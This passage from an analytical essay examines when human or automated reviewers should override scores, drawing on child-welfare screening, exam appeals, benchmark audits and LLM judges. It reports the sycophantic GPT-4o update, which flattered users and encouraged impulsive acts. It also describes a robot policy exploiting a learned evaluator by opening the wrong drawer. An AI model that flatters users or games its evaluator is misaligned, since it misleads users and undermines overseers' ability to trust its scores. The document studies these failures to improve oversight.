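Workers didn't follow the displayed scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only around 30% of the others. Reports that should have been flagged led to an investigation about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

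The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the workers were often right about the low scores. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case. Among screened-in reports in the same range of displayed scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. There is no such evidence about the reports that workers screened out, because nobody investigated them.

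The workers clearly met the first condition. They heard the calls and could look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned to do this before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience probably helped, and they ask whether later recruits, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. The workers may not have recognized any scores as wrong. An alarming call may have led them to screen in a child whose correct score also happened to be high.

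Workers screened out 34 of every 100 flagged reports, and 43% of the reports whose flag was mistaken. To meet the break-even rule, at least 17 of the 34 overrides had to correct a mistaken flag, which would require about 40 of the 100 flags to be mistaken (17 divided by 0.43). The true number was probably much lower, because most displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones. If the recalculated score is the standard, the workers therefore probably overturned more correct flags than mistaken ones.

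But the recalculated score can't settle whether an override was right, because it only estimates risk. The workers had to decide whether to investigate now, taking into account recent investigations and the county's resources, so screening out a correctly flagged report can be the right decision. The study therefore shows that people with their own sources of information can compensate for many wrong scores, especially ones that are too low, but not how many of their overrides were right.

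As far as the study shows, the overrides also didn't reveal the fault to the workers. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might instead have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

### Appeals against exam grades in Texas

Texas gives school districts a formal way to challenge scores. Since December 2023, the state has graded written answers on its standardized tests, known as STAAR, with a learned evaluator, a computer program trained on thousands of answers that people had graded. People also check a quarter of exam scores. Officials say having people grade everything would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

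Districts can ask for a human to regrade an exam. KSAT, a San Antonio television station, reports that requests to regrade reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as the year before. The share of requests that succeeded therefore seems to have fallen from roughly 31% to 21%, presumably because districts were challenging scores they had less reason to doubt.

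People had given 42% of the scores that were later raised, and the computer had given 58%, so the human graders made mistakes too. These figures don't show which grader is worse, because the state may give people the harder answers to grade, and districts may challenge the two kinds of score at different rates. Less than 0.5% of all answers had their scores changed, but that doesn't show that the original grades were more than 99.5% accurate, because nobody rescored most of the other answers.

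KSAT mentions only score increases and doesn't say whether regrading can lower a score. The fee doesn't settle this, since a district pays $50 per test if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. If scores can only rise, even random errors by the second grader raise the results on average. Suppose two equally good graders both make random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Keeping the higher of their two scores gives a result that is 0.56 points too high on average, although neither grader is too generous.

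The appeals are one-sided even if scores can fall, because no district has a reason to challenge a score that looks too high. The state adds to the imbalance by automatically rescoring certain longer answers, free of charge, when an exam is one point short of the next performance level. One district therefore used its own requests for students who were two points short. A mistake matters more when a score is just below a threshold, although being that close isn't evidence that a mistake was made.

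Suppose that 500 students score just below a threshold and 500 just above it, and that 100 in each group belong in the other. Half the students pass, which is also the share who deserve to. A reviewer then checks the scores, fixing 80% of the errors and wrongly reversing 10% of the correct results.

| Scores reviewed | Students who pass | Wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 200 |
| Only those below the threshold | 620 | 160 |
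| All | 500 | 120 |

Reviewing only the students who failed gives 40 more students the right result but makes the pass rate 12 points too high. So a one-sided appeal can make individual scores more accurate but their average less accurate.

The average matters in Texas because schools receive grades from A to F that depend on how many students reach each level, and the state can replace the elected board of a district whose schools keep doing badly. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring, and 34% received a higher score. The district estimates that these and the automatic rescores together improved the grades of five schools. The North East district examined several students' scores, decided that appeals wouldn't be worthwhile, and submitted none. Part of the difference between two schools' grades may therefore come from how much their districts appealed.

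There is a reasonable case for letting students appeal without risking a lower score. A student who wrongly fails may have to take remedial classes or be unable to graduate, which is probably worse than the harm from an undeserved pass. If appeals could lower scores, some students with good grounds would not dare to appeal. One-sided appeals are therefore defensible for protecting individual students, but not for measuring schools. Texas could keep the raised scores for students and estimate each school's results from a random sample of exams, rescored by people who don't know which side of the threshold each exam fell on.

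### The GPT-4o update

In Texas, many of the appeals turned out to be right. Before updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI had to decide whether to override the update's good scores when its only evidence against them was its testers' unease. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

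OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It chose to trust the users' reactions, a decision it now calls wrong.

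The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the A/B test probably shared a bias with the new reward. Its good result was therefore weak evidence that the reward had done no harm.

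Whether OpenAI should have overridden the good ratings depends only on what it knew on 24 April. The testers had information that the ratings lacked. They had spent a long time with the model and knew the Model Spec, the company's standard for its behavior, whereas a thumbs-up shows only that a user was pleased. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a complaint about sycophancy would have been a legitimate ground for an override. But the testers hadn't made that complaint clearly, so OpenAI would have been acting on a feeling that it could not yet connect to the standard.

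The testers' track record was also uncertain. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, too few to show how often testers' unease predicted a real problem. If testers say that something feels off about most new models, their unease is weak evidence of a problem with any one of them.

These doubts would have been good reasons not to abandon the update, but OpenAI could have delayed it. Suppose a bad release does ten times as much harm as a needless delay, and a delay would be long enough to find the fault. Waiting is then better if the chance of a bad release is above one in eleven. Complaints from several experienced testers about a quality that no test measured, along with a known risk and a new reward based on user approval, seem enough to put the chance above that level. OpenAI therefore knew enough to justify a delay, and it could have used the testers'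 complaints to decide what to investigate.

OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. This settles the question before the next dispute. The rule applies only to blocking releases, so testers who love a model can't get it released despite bad results. That is sensible if bad releases do more harm than delays, but it will hold back some good updates. To know how many, OpenAI would need to record which releases it blocked and what it later found in them.

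### Whether people can do the job

Many laws rely on people to override bad scores. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasize human discretion and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most people can't do what these policies ask of them.

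Much of Green's evidence concerns overrides that do harm. American judges often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who have the same risk score. Other people trust algorithms too much. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training doesn't eliminate automation bias, and explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green also sees a difficulty in asking people to judge an algorithm's predictions when the government adopted it because it predicts better than those people do.

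Green thinks such policies can do harm even when the reviewers are conscientious, because they make a bad algorithm look safe and shift the blame to the person who uses it. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a careless investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if people must constantly override an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

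The break-even rule supports part of this argument. Some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, which gives reviewers a reason to disagree. If an algorithm's pass-or-fail verdicts are right 99% of the time and reviewers override 5% of them to look independent, at least four in five overrides are wrong.

But the evidence from Allegheny County counts against the claim that people can't catch an algorithm's errors. Green acknowledges this evidence and cites other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' decisions worse. The results may differ partly because the call workers had information independent of the faulty score, while a person who sees only the score and a short explanation has little to check it against. Green's conclusion is also about averages, and a group whose overrides do harm overall may still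 make good ones when the fault is easy to verify. His argument is therefore much stronger against a general duty to oversee an algorithm than against a narrow power to correct particular kinds of error.

Green doesn't recommend leaving decisions to algorithms either. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits its purpose and that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He also sees promise in asking reviewers to reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Someone checking an LLM judge could likewise grade an answer before looking at the judge's score. This keeps the score from influencing the reviewer's first opinion, though it doesn't give them new information.

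Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in education, employment and policing. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

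These rules make an override possible but don't set out when one is justified. A reviewer who reverses every correct score has the same power as one who fixes only errors, and Article 14 doesn't limit how many mistakes a reviewer may make. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist's warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea, although people don't always judge an AI system's decisions well.

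Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because an amending law postponed its original start date of 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and employment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Providers and the organizations that deploy their systems could use the extra time to measure how many errors their reviewers fix and how many they introduce.

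## Measuring how reliable a judge is

An overseer can measure a judge's errors by giving it outputs whose correct grades the overseer already knows. The same test works for a human grader, a reward model and an LLM judge. To test a reviewer who overrides scores, the overseer supplies some scores known to be wrong and some known to be correct, then counts how many wrong ones the reviewer fixes and how many correct ones the reviewer wrongly changes. It helps to mix these scores into the reviewer's ordinary work so that the reviewer doesn't take special care with them. A reviewer who fixes 40 of 50 planted errors and reverses 20 of 200 correct scores has a fix rate of 80%, give or take 11 points, and a wrong-reversal rate of 10%, give or take 4 points.

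The test outputs have to resemble the ones the judge will grade later, which is difficult because training changes the policy's outputs. Suppose a judge grades 97% of ordinary outputs correctly but misgrades every output that uses a certain trick. If 2% of outputs use the trick, the judge is 95% accurate. Once the policy has learned to use the trick in 60% of outputs, the judge's accuracy falls to 39%.

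### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

An evaluator can pass the usual tests and still train a policy to do the wrong thing. Developers commonly trust an evaluator if it separates successes from failures and the policy's success rate rises during training. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that both happened while a robot learned to act on the wrong object.

Luo and colleagues trained a robot policy on the scores of Robometer, a learned evaluator that estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on a simulator's own measure of task completion. The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The simulator, which tracks the position of every object, supplied the true result of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer opened at least 54 mm. It was a wrong-drawer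 failure if the robot instead pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. Each run used 5,040 attempts, and they tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

| Source of the reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned evaluator | 23.1% | 25.7% |
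| Simulator | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer, with the other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% |

Robometer raised the success rate by 10 points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by the same amount, and a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed that rise.

Robometer's accuracy looked good too. A common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's attempts it was 0.850. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer one, it was only 0.539, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of failures, so

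0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. A second series of runs, from a different starting policy, came close to this, with an AUROC of 0.372 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.813 overall.

In the first series, Robometer ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures on average, but only slightly (0.64 against 0.61). This didn't prevent the damage, because both scored far above the remaining failures, which averaged about 0.18 given the overall average of 0.32. If every attempt gets the average score of its type and the KL penalty has strength 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the remaining failures.

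Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can make before training. They run the starting policy, label its attempts by type, and compare the average score of each suspicious type with that of the attempts it could replace. In the drawer task, it could replace any of the attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but chose between two cubes by their position, so a wrong stack could mainly replace a correct one. The researchers predicted that Robometer would cause trouble in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

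The check was right in all nine main studies, though the researchers made two of the predictions after training. It needs labels for 120 to 512 attempts, a small fraction of those in a training run. In a further set of drawer experiments, the growth in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap in average scores, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures.

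The last row of the table shows a repair. Before Robometer scores an attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the frames again, so the robot gets no credit for moving the wrong drawer. Both the problem and the repair carried over to a real robot. In 120 trials per method, the wrong drawer opened in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure and 10.8% after training with the repair. The size of the difference between the first two rates is uncertain, with an interval of about 4 to 25 points.

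These are only two tasks, and the check works only for a type of failure that someone has thought of. For language models, an overseer could apply it to answers that flatter the user or that are long and wrong. An overall accuracy figure for the evaluator would not replace this check.

### Testing a judge against itself

Some tests of a judge don't require knowing the correct grades. The overseer asks the judge the same question in two forms that ought to get the same answer, and if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. In the simplest version, the overseer asks the judge to compare two outputs, then asks again with their order swapped. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where LLM judges compared research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict in both orders in at least 89.0% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least 80.3%.

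In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) varied how many rules the judge sees. In one of their examples, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. An AI system replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks but, according to Liao and colleagues, doesn't advise seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the rule among many others.

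The Princeton University researchers tested six LLM judges on 500 conversations with a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and the judges were nearly always more lenient when given the whole set. Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as the rule to be concise. But the judges also became more lenient about rules at the Model Spec's highest level of authority, such as the rule to act within an agreed scope.

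Liao and colleagues also measured how often a judge contradicted itself about a whole conversation. A conversation violates a set of rules if it breaks any one of them, so a judge that finds a violation when checking a single rule should also find one when checking the set. The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. They could combine verdicts correctly, since the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones when they had to list those first. The inconsistency therefore came from reading individual rules differently when checking them as a set.

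Chance may explain part of the growth with the number of rules. If its errors on the 57 rules were independent, a judge that sees one rule at a time and wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time would report at least one violation in 44% of faultless conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison of violation rates is therefore better evidence of leniency than the inconsistency rate.

Neither measure determines which verdict is correct. A judge that sees only the rule to be creative may object to a plain answer about medicine, then may have good reason to withdraw the objection when it sees the other rules. Such leniency is harder to defend for a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions.

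The researchers tried three remedies. Instructions helped some judges and harmed others. Making the judge give a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges but increased it for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. When the researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B for overall verdicts that matched its own separate verdicts, its inconsistency rate on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. The training changed 36% of its overall verdicts but only about 4% of its verdicts on single rules.

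The third remedy was to rewrite the rules. In a procedure called RuleForge, a model alternates between looking for cases that the rules leave ambiguous and revising the rules to settle them. The two best of ten attempts made 18% and 21% of new conversations consistent and only 4% inconsistent. Both revised sets stated which rules take priority, a decision the original set had left to the judge.

A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Liao and colleagues say they could equally well have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall ones, which would have made the judge consistently lenient. A judge that never finds a violation would get a perfect score on their consistency test. Asking a judge the same question again has a similar weakness. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), when a model's first answer was wrong, its second answer was the same 41% to 77% of the time, depending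 on the task.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With several judges, an overseer can sometimes estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any correct grades. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979, motivated by cases in which doctors question the same patient and record different answers.

The simplest case has three equally accurate judges who each give a pass or a fail. If their errors are independent, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

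agreement = accuracy² + (1 − accuracy)²

If each pair of judges agrees 82% of the time, each judge is 90% accurate, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Judges who are 10% accurate would agree just as often, so the overseer also has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

If the judges' accuracies differ, agreement still determines them, as long as there are at least three judges. Write c for 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If a judge's accuracy is the same on good and bad outputs, then for any two judges

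2 × agreement − 1 = c₁ × c₂

Suppose judge X agrees with each of judges Y and Z 68% of the time, and Y and Z agree with each other 58% of the time. The products of their c values are then 0.36 for X and Y, 0.36 for X and Z, and 0.16 for Y and Z. X's c is √(0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16) = 0.9, so X is 95% accurate. The same calculation gives 70% for Y and Z. With only two judges, there would be one equation for two unknowns, and so no unique solution.

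Dawid and Skene's full method allows each judge to have different error rates on good and bad outputs, and proceeds by repeated guesses:

1. Guess which outputs are good, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate each judge's false-positive and false-negative rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

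The third step gives accurate judges more influence. If half of all outputs are good, and X passes an output that Y and Z fail, the odds that it is good are (0.95/0.05) × (0.3/0.7)², or about 3.5 to 1, even though the majority failed it.

The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If three judges make the same mistakes, and only on the same 10% of outputs, they always agree, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 100% instead of 90%. If half of each judge's errors are shared and half are independent, the estimate is 95%. Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this bias, just as it doesn't with ensembles used as rewards.

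### How often judges make the same mistakes

LLM judges often share mistakes. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared models' verdicts on replies to hateful posts with experts' verdicts. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the models compared replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B agreed with the experts more than any other model did, but its kappa with them was only 0.107. Its average kappa with the other eleven models was 0.390. Measuring its reliability by its agreement with other models would have made it look like a much better judge than the experts' verdicts suggest.

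Judges from different companies aren't necessarily more independent than those from the same company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than any other pair of different models, including two Qwen models of different sizes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 difficult science questions that both got wrong, when about 3 would be expected by chance. With so few questions this could be luck, but both models gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence.

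Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if errors were independent. If eight independent judges are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are wrong in about one of every 900 cases where they all agree. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers to a medical question often agreed, but 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on a fourth, expert-level benchmark.

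Low agreement among people doesn't prove that they are bad judges, either. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the two LLM judges gave the same verdict on research ideas 82% of the time, while human judges did so only 44% of the time. In many of the disagreements between people and models, one side had called a tie, so some judges may have been more willing to call two ideas equal. Concluding from the 82% that the models were 90% accurate would also require assuming that their errors are independent, which these other studies contradict.

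An overseer can get trusted labels for a modest sample and measure how often the judges are wrong together, then choose judges whose errors differ, whatever company they come from. In the fact-checking study, accuracy rose by 10 points when a judge was replaced with the system whose errors were least like its own, and by 3 points when it was replaced with the most similar system. This result is based on only six systems.

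### When the tests are wrong

Trusted labels can be wrong, so overseers sometimes have to audit them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change real software and hidden tests check whether the changes work. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark after finding serious faults in its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

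An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task, forming an opinion from the task itself before they saw the filter's analysis.

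The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI reports that the judgments overlapped in 74% of cases, but this figure concerns the kinds of fault that the agent review had identified, not how often the two reviews agreed that a task was broken. Of the 286 flagged tasks, at least 163 must be on both lists, because 200 and 249 add up to 163 more than 286. The two reviews therefore gave the same verdict on between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks. Two reviews that picked 200 and 249 of these tasks at random would agree on about 65%.

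OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This suggests that they rejected few of the agent review's objections, so the true rate is probably near the top of the range. Even there, kappa would be only about 0.5, because both reviews called most of the flagged tasks broken and would often have agreed by chance.

The reviews differed most over tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes (a false positive). The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Other tasks had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed (false negatives). If 30% of tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

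Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. If some of them are also broken, both reviews underestimate the total. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks, mixed in with the flagged ones, would have helped estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often the engineers object to a sound task. Still, two reviews with different methods both found more than a quarter of the tasks broken, which is good reason to distrust small differences between models' scores. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

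### When models outvote the answer key

In multiple-choice tests, models' answers can point to mistakes in the answer key. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used test of academic knowledge. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reported an expert review called MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions contained errors. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder later gave 5,406 of the questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve models chose the same answer on 69 questions where that answer differed from the key.

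One of these was about what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models' answer, that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, was right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already found the answer key wrong in 34 of the 69 disputes. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, judged the key wrong in 29 and left six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and in the other the experts preferred a third answer. The 34 earlier rulings are stronger evidence because those experts reviewed the questions separately, whereas Yue and Vance examined their 35 knowing that the models had disputed the key.

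Unanimous opposition missed many errors, though. Of 85 wrong keys in the sample that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, it picked out only those 34.

Whether to believe such a consensus depends on how often the models all make the same mistake. Suppose 6.5% of keys are wrong, and twelve models unanimously choose another answer in 40% of those cases, as they did with the 85 known errors. The table gives the chance that the key is wrong when the models unanimously choose another answer.

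| How often all twelve models reject a correct key for the same wrong answer | Chance that a disputed key is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 1 question in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 50 | 58% |
| 1 in 20 | 36% |

If Yue and Vance's rulings are right, only the six unresolved disputes in their sample can be cases of this kind, or about one question in 900. The models' objections therefore deserve great weight on MMLU. An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on a harder version of MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer against the key, and six of those questions were faulty or had a faulty key. But the key was usually right on the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, so agreement on a different answer is much better evidence against a key than every model missing the question.

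A shared answer is also less reliable on harder questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and audited the answer keys of 612. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question without seeing the other models' answers, then judged the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined all 136 objections and upheld 125. The audit included 60 questions because all twelve models had agreed with the key, and none of the upheld objections concerned these questions, which suggests that the auditor didn't object at random.

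At least eight of the models agreed on the same alternative for 94 questions that all twelve had supposedly missed. An objection to the key survived for 59 of the 94, but the second reviewer chose the models' answer for only 45. Replacing the key with the models' answer in all 94 cases would therefore have been wrong about half the time by that reviewer's judgment. (The auditor was itself an LLM, so it may also have shared some of the models' mistakes.)

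Of the 107 questions that the twelve models missed, 18 had surviving objections that the key was plainly wrong. Another 46 were ambiguous or had a second answer that was just as good. An overseer can replace a wrong key, but it's better to discard an ambiguous question because no replacement key would fix it. Discarding all 125 questions with surviving objections raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the models' order unchanged, except that it separated two that had been tied.

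A consensus of learned judges is thus a good reason to investigate a human key, but only a check against evidence should overturn the key. For the entertainment-system question, anyone who knows how GDP is calculated can verify the models' answer. Retrieved documents can also help. *Unanimously Wrong* asked for each unanimous answer again after adding documents that contradicted it. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones, so the documents helped to separate the two, though most wrong answers stayed the same. Telling the model to argue against the consensus, without new documents, changed none of 746 answers.

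If the key records people's preferences, the models' disagreement is a much weaker reason to overturn it, unless they identify a factual error that people missed.

When nobody can examine every dispute, an overseer can use a more refined signal than a vote to decide which answer keys to check first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) compares how often stronger and weaker models agree with the key, and treats the key as suspect if the stronger models agree less often. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the others.

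Looking for answer keys that models dispute can't uncover a wrong key that the models have memorized. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found that in law and formal logic, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, possibly because they had seen the faulty keys in training. Correcting only the disputed keys is also one-sided and tends to raise the models' scores. An overseer should therefore have people review a random sample of the questions on which the models and the key agree.

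## Whether the checking of judges can end

The people who review that sample can be wrong too. An overseer could ask experts to check them, but then someone would have to check the experts. As an argument, the difficulty has three steps:

1. An override is justified only if the judge who makes it is reliable.
2. Only a further judgment can show that this judge is reliable.
3. That further judgment needs the same justification as the first.

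If all three are true, nobody can justify an override without completing an endless series of checks. But the argument applies equally to leaving a score alone, because that also means trusting a judge.

Around 200 AD, the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus described the same difficulty about knowledge in general. To settle a dispute about what is true, people need a criterion for telling truth from falsehood. But they also disagree about the criterion, and to settle that dispute they would need a criterion they already accepted. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Sextus recommended suspending judgment, which an overseer can't do, since training continues with one score or another.

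The third step is too strong, because a check on a judge can still work when it is much less reliable than the judge. For pass-or-fail scores, overrides reduce the number of errors if more than half of them are right. Suppose that 80% of a reviewer's overrides are right, and that an auditor assesses each one correctly only 60% of the time. The auditor then approves 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of them. If exactly half the overrides were right, the auditor would approve 50%, so an approval rate above half is evidence that the reviewer is helping. This auditor needs about 270 overrides to tell 56% from 50%, while an auditor who is right 90% of the time would need about 17 to detect that the reviewer is helping.

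However, this works only if the auditor's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. Suppose the auditor shares the reviewer's blind spots and approves 90% of the right overrides but also 60% of the wrong ones. The auditor would then approve 69% of the overrides made by a reviewer who is right only 30% of the time.

### Where to stop

An organization can end the series of checks by convention, giving some authority the last word. The American judge Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court is infallible only because it is final. Finality is enough when the authority also sets the standard. OpenAI decides what its Model Spec requires, so its ruling on whether the Model Spec forbids flattery may be unwise but can hardly be mistaken. But an authority with the last word can still be wrong about a question of fact, such as whether a program crashes on an empty file. Gao and colleagues'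 gold reward model had the last word on their riddle, and it scored "a pothole" above "a sponge" as the answer.

An overseer could also rely on agreement among separate judges. Their agreement can be used to estimate their accuracy, but only if they do better than chance and their errors are independent, and LLM judges' errors are often correlated. To check for independence, the overseer needs trusted labels, and must then justify trusting those labels.

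The third reply is to test judgments against later outcomes. This assumes that the outcome arrives in time to be useful, that someone observes it whichever way the judge decided, and that it measures the right thing. When call workers in Allegheny County screened out a report, nobody learned what an investigation would have found. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery confirmed testers' unease, but only after OpenAI had released the model. Users' thumbs-up ratings were also outcomes, but they favored flattery.

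Where good outcomes exist, they are still the best of the three, because they are usually easier to judge than the original question. Reviewers who disagree about whether a program is correct will seldom disagree about whether it crashed. If each check is easier than the judgment it checks, the series soon reaches something that nobody seriously disputes. There may be no easier question for judging the quality of a poem, or of advice whose effects take years to appear.

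### Rewards that may be corrupt

The regress has a mathematical counterpart in reinforcement learning. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn if the rewards it observes may be wrong. They started from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. To this they added a corruption function C, which turns the true reward of a state s into the reward that the agent observes there:

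observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and C can leave the reward unchanged in some states and distort it in others. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor C. Its regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the process.

One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Suppose the robot can stay in any of five places and receives a reward every minute. The table shows two possible worlds in which it would observe the same rewards.

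| Place | Observed reward | True reward, world 1 | True reward, world 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Living room | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bedroom | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shower | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

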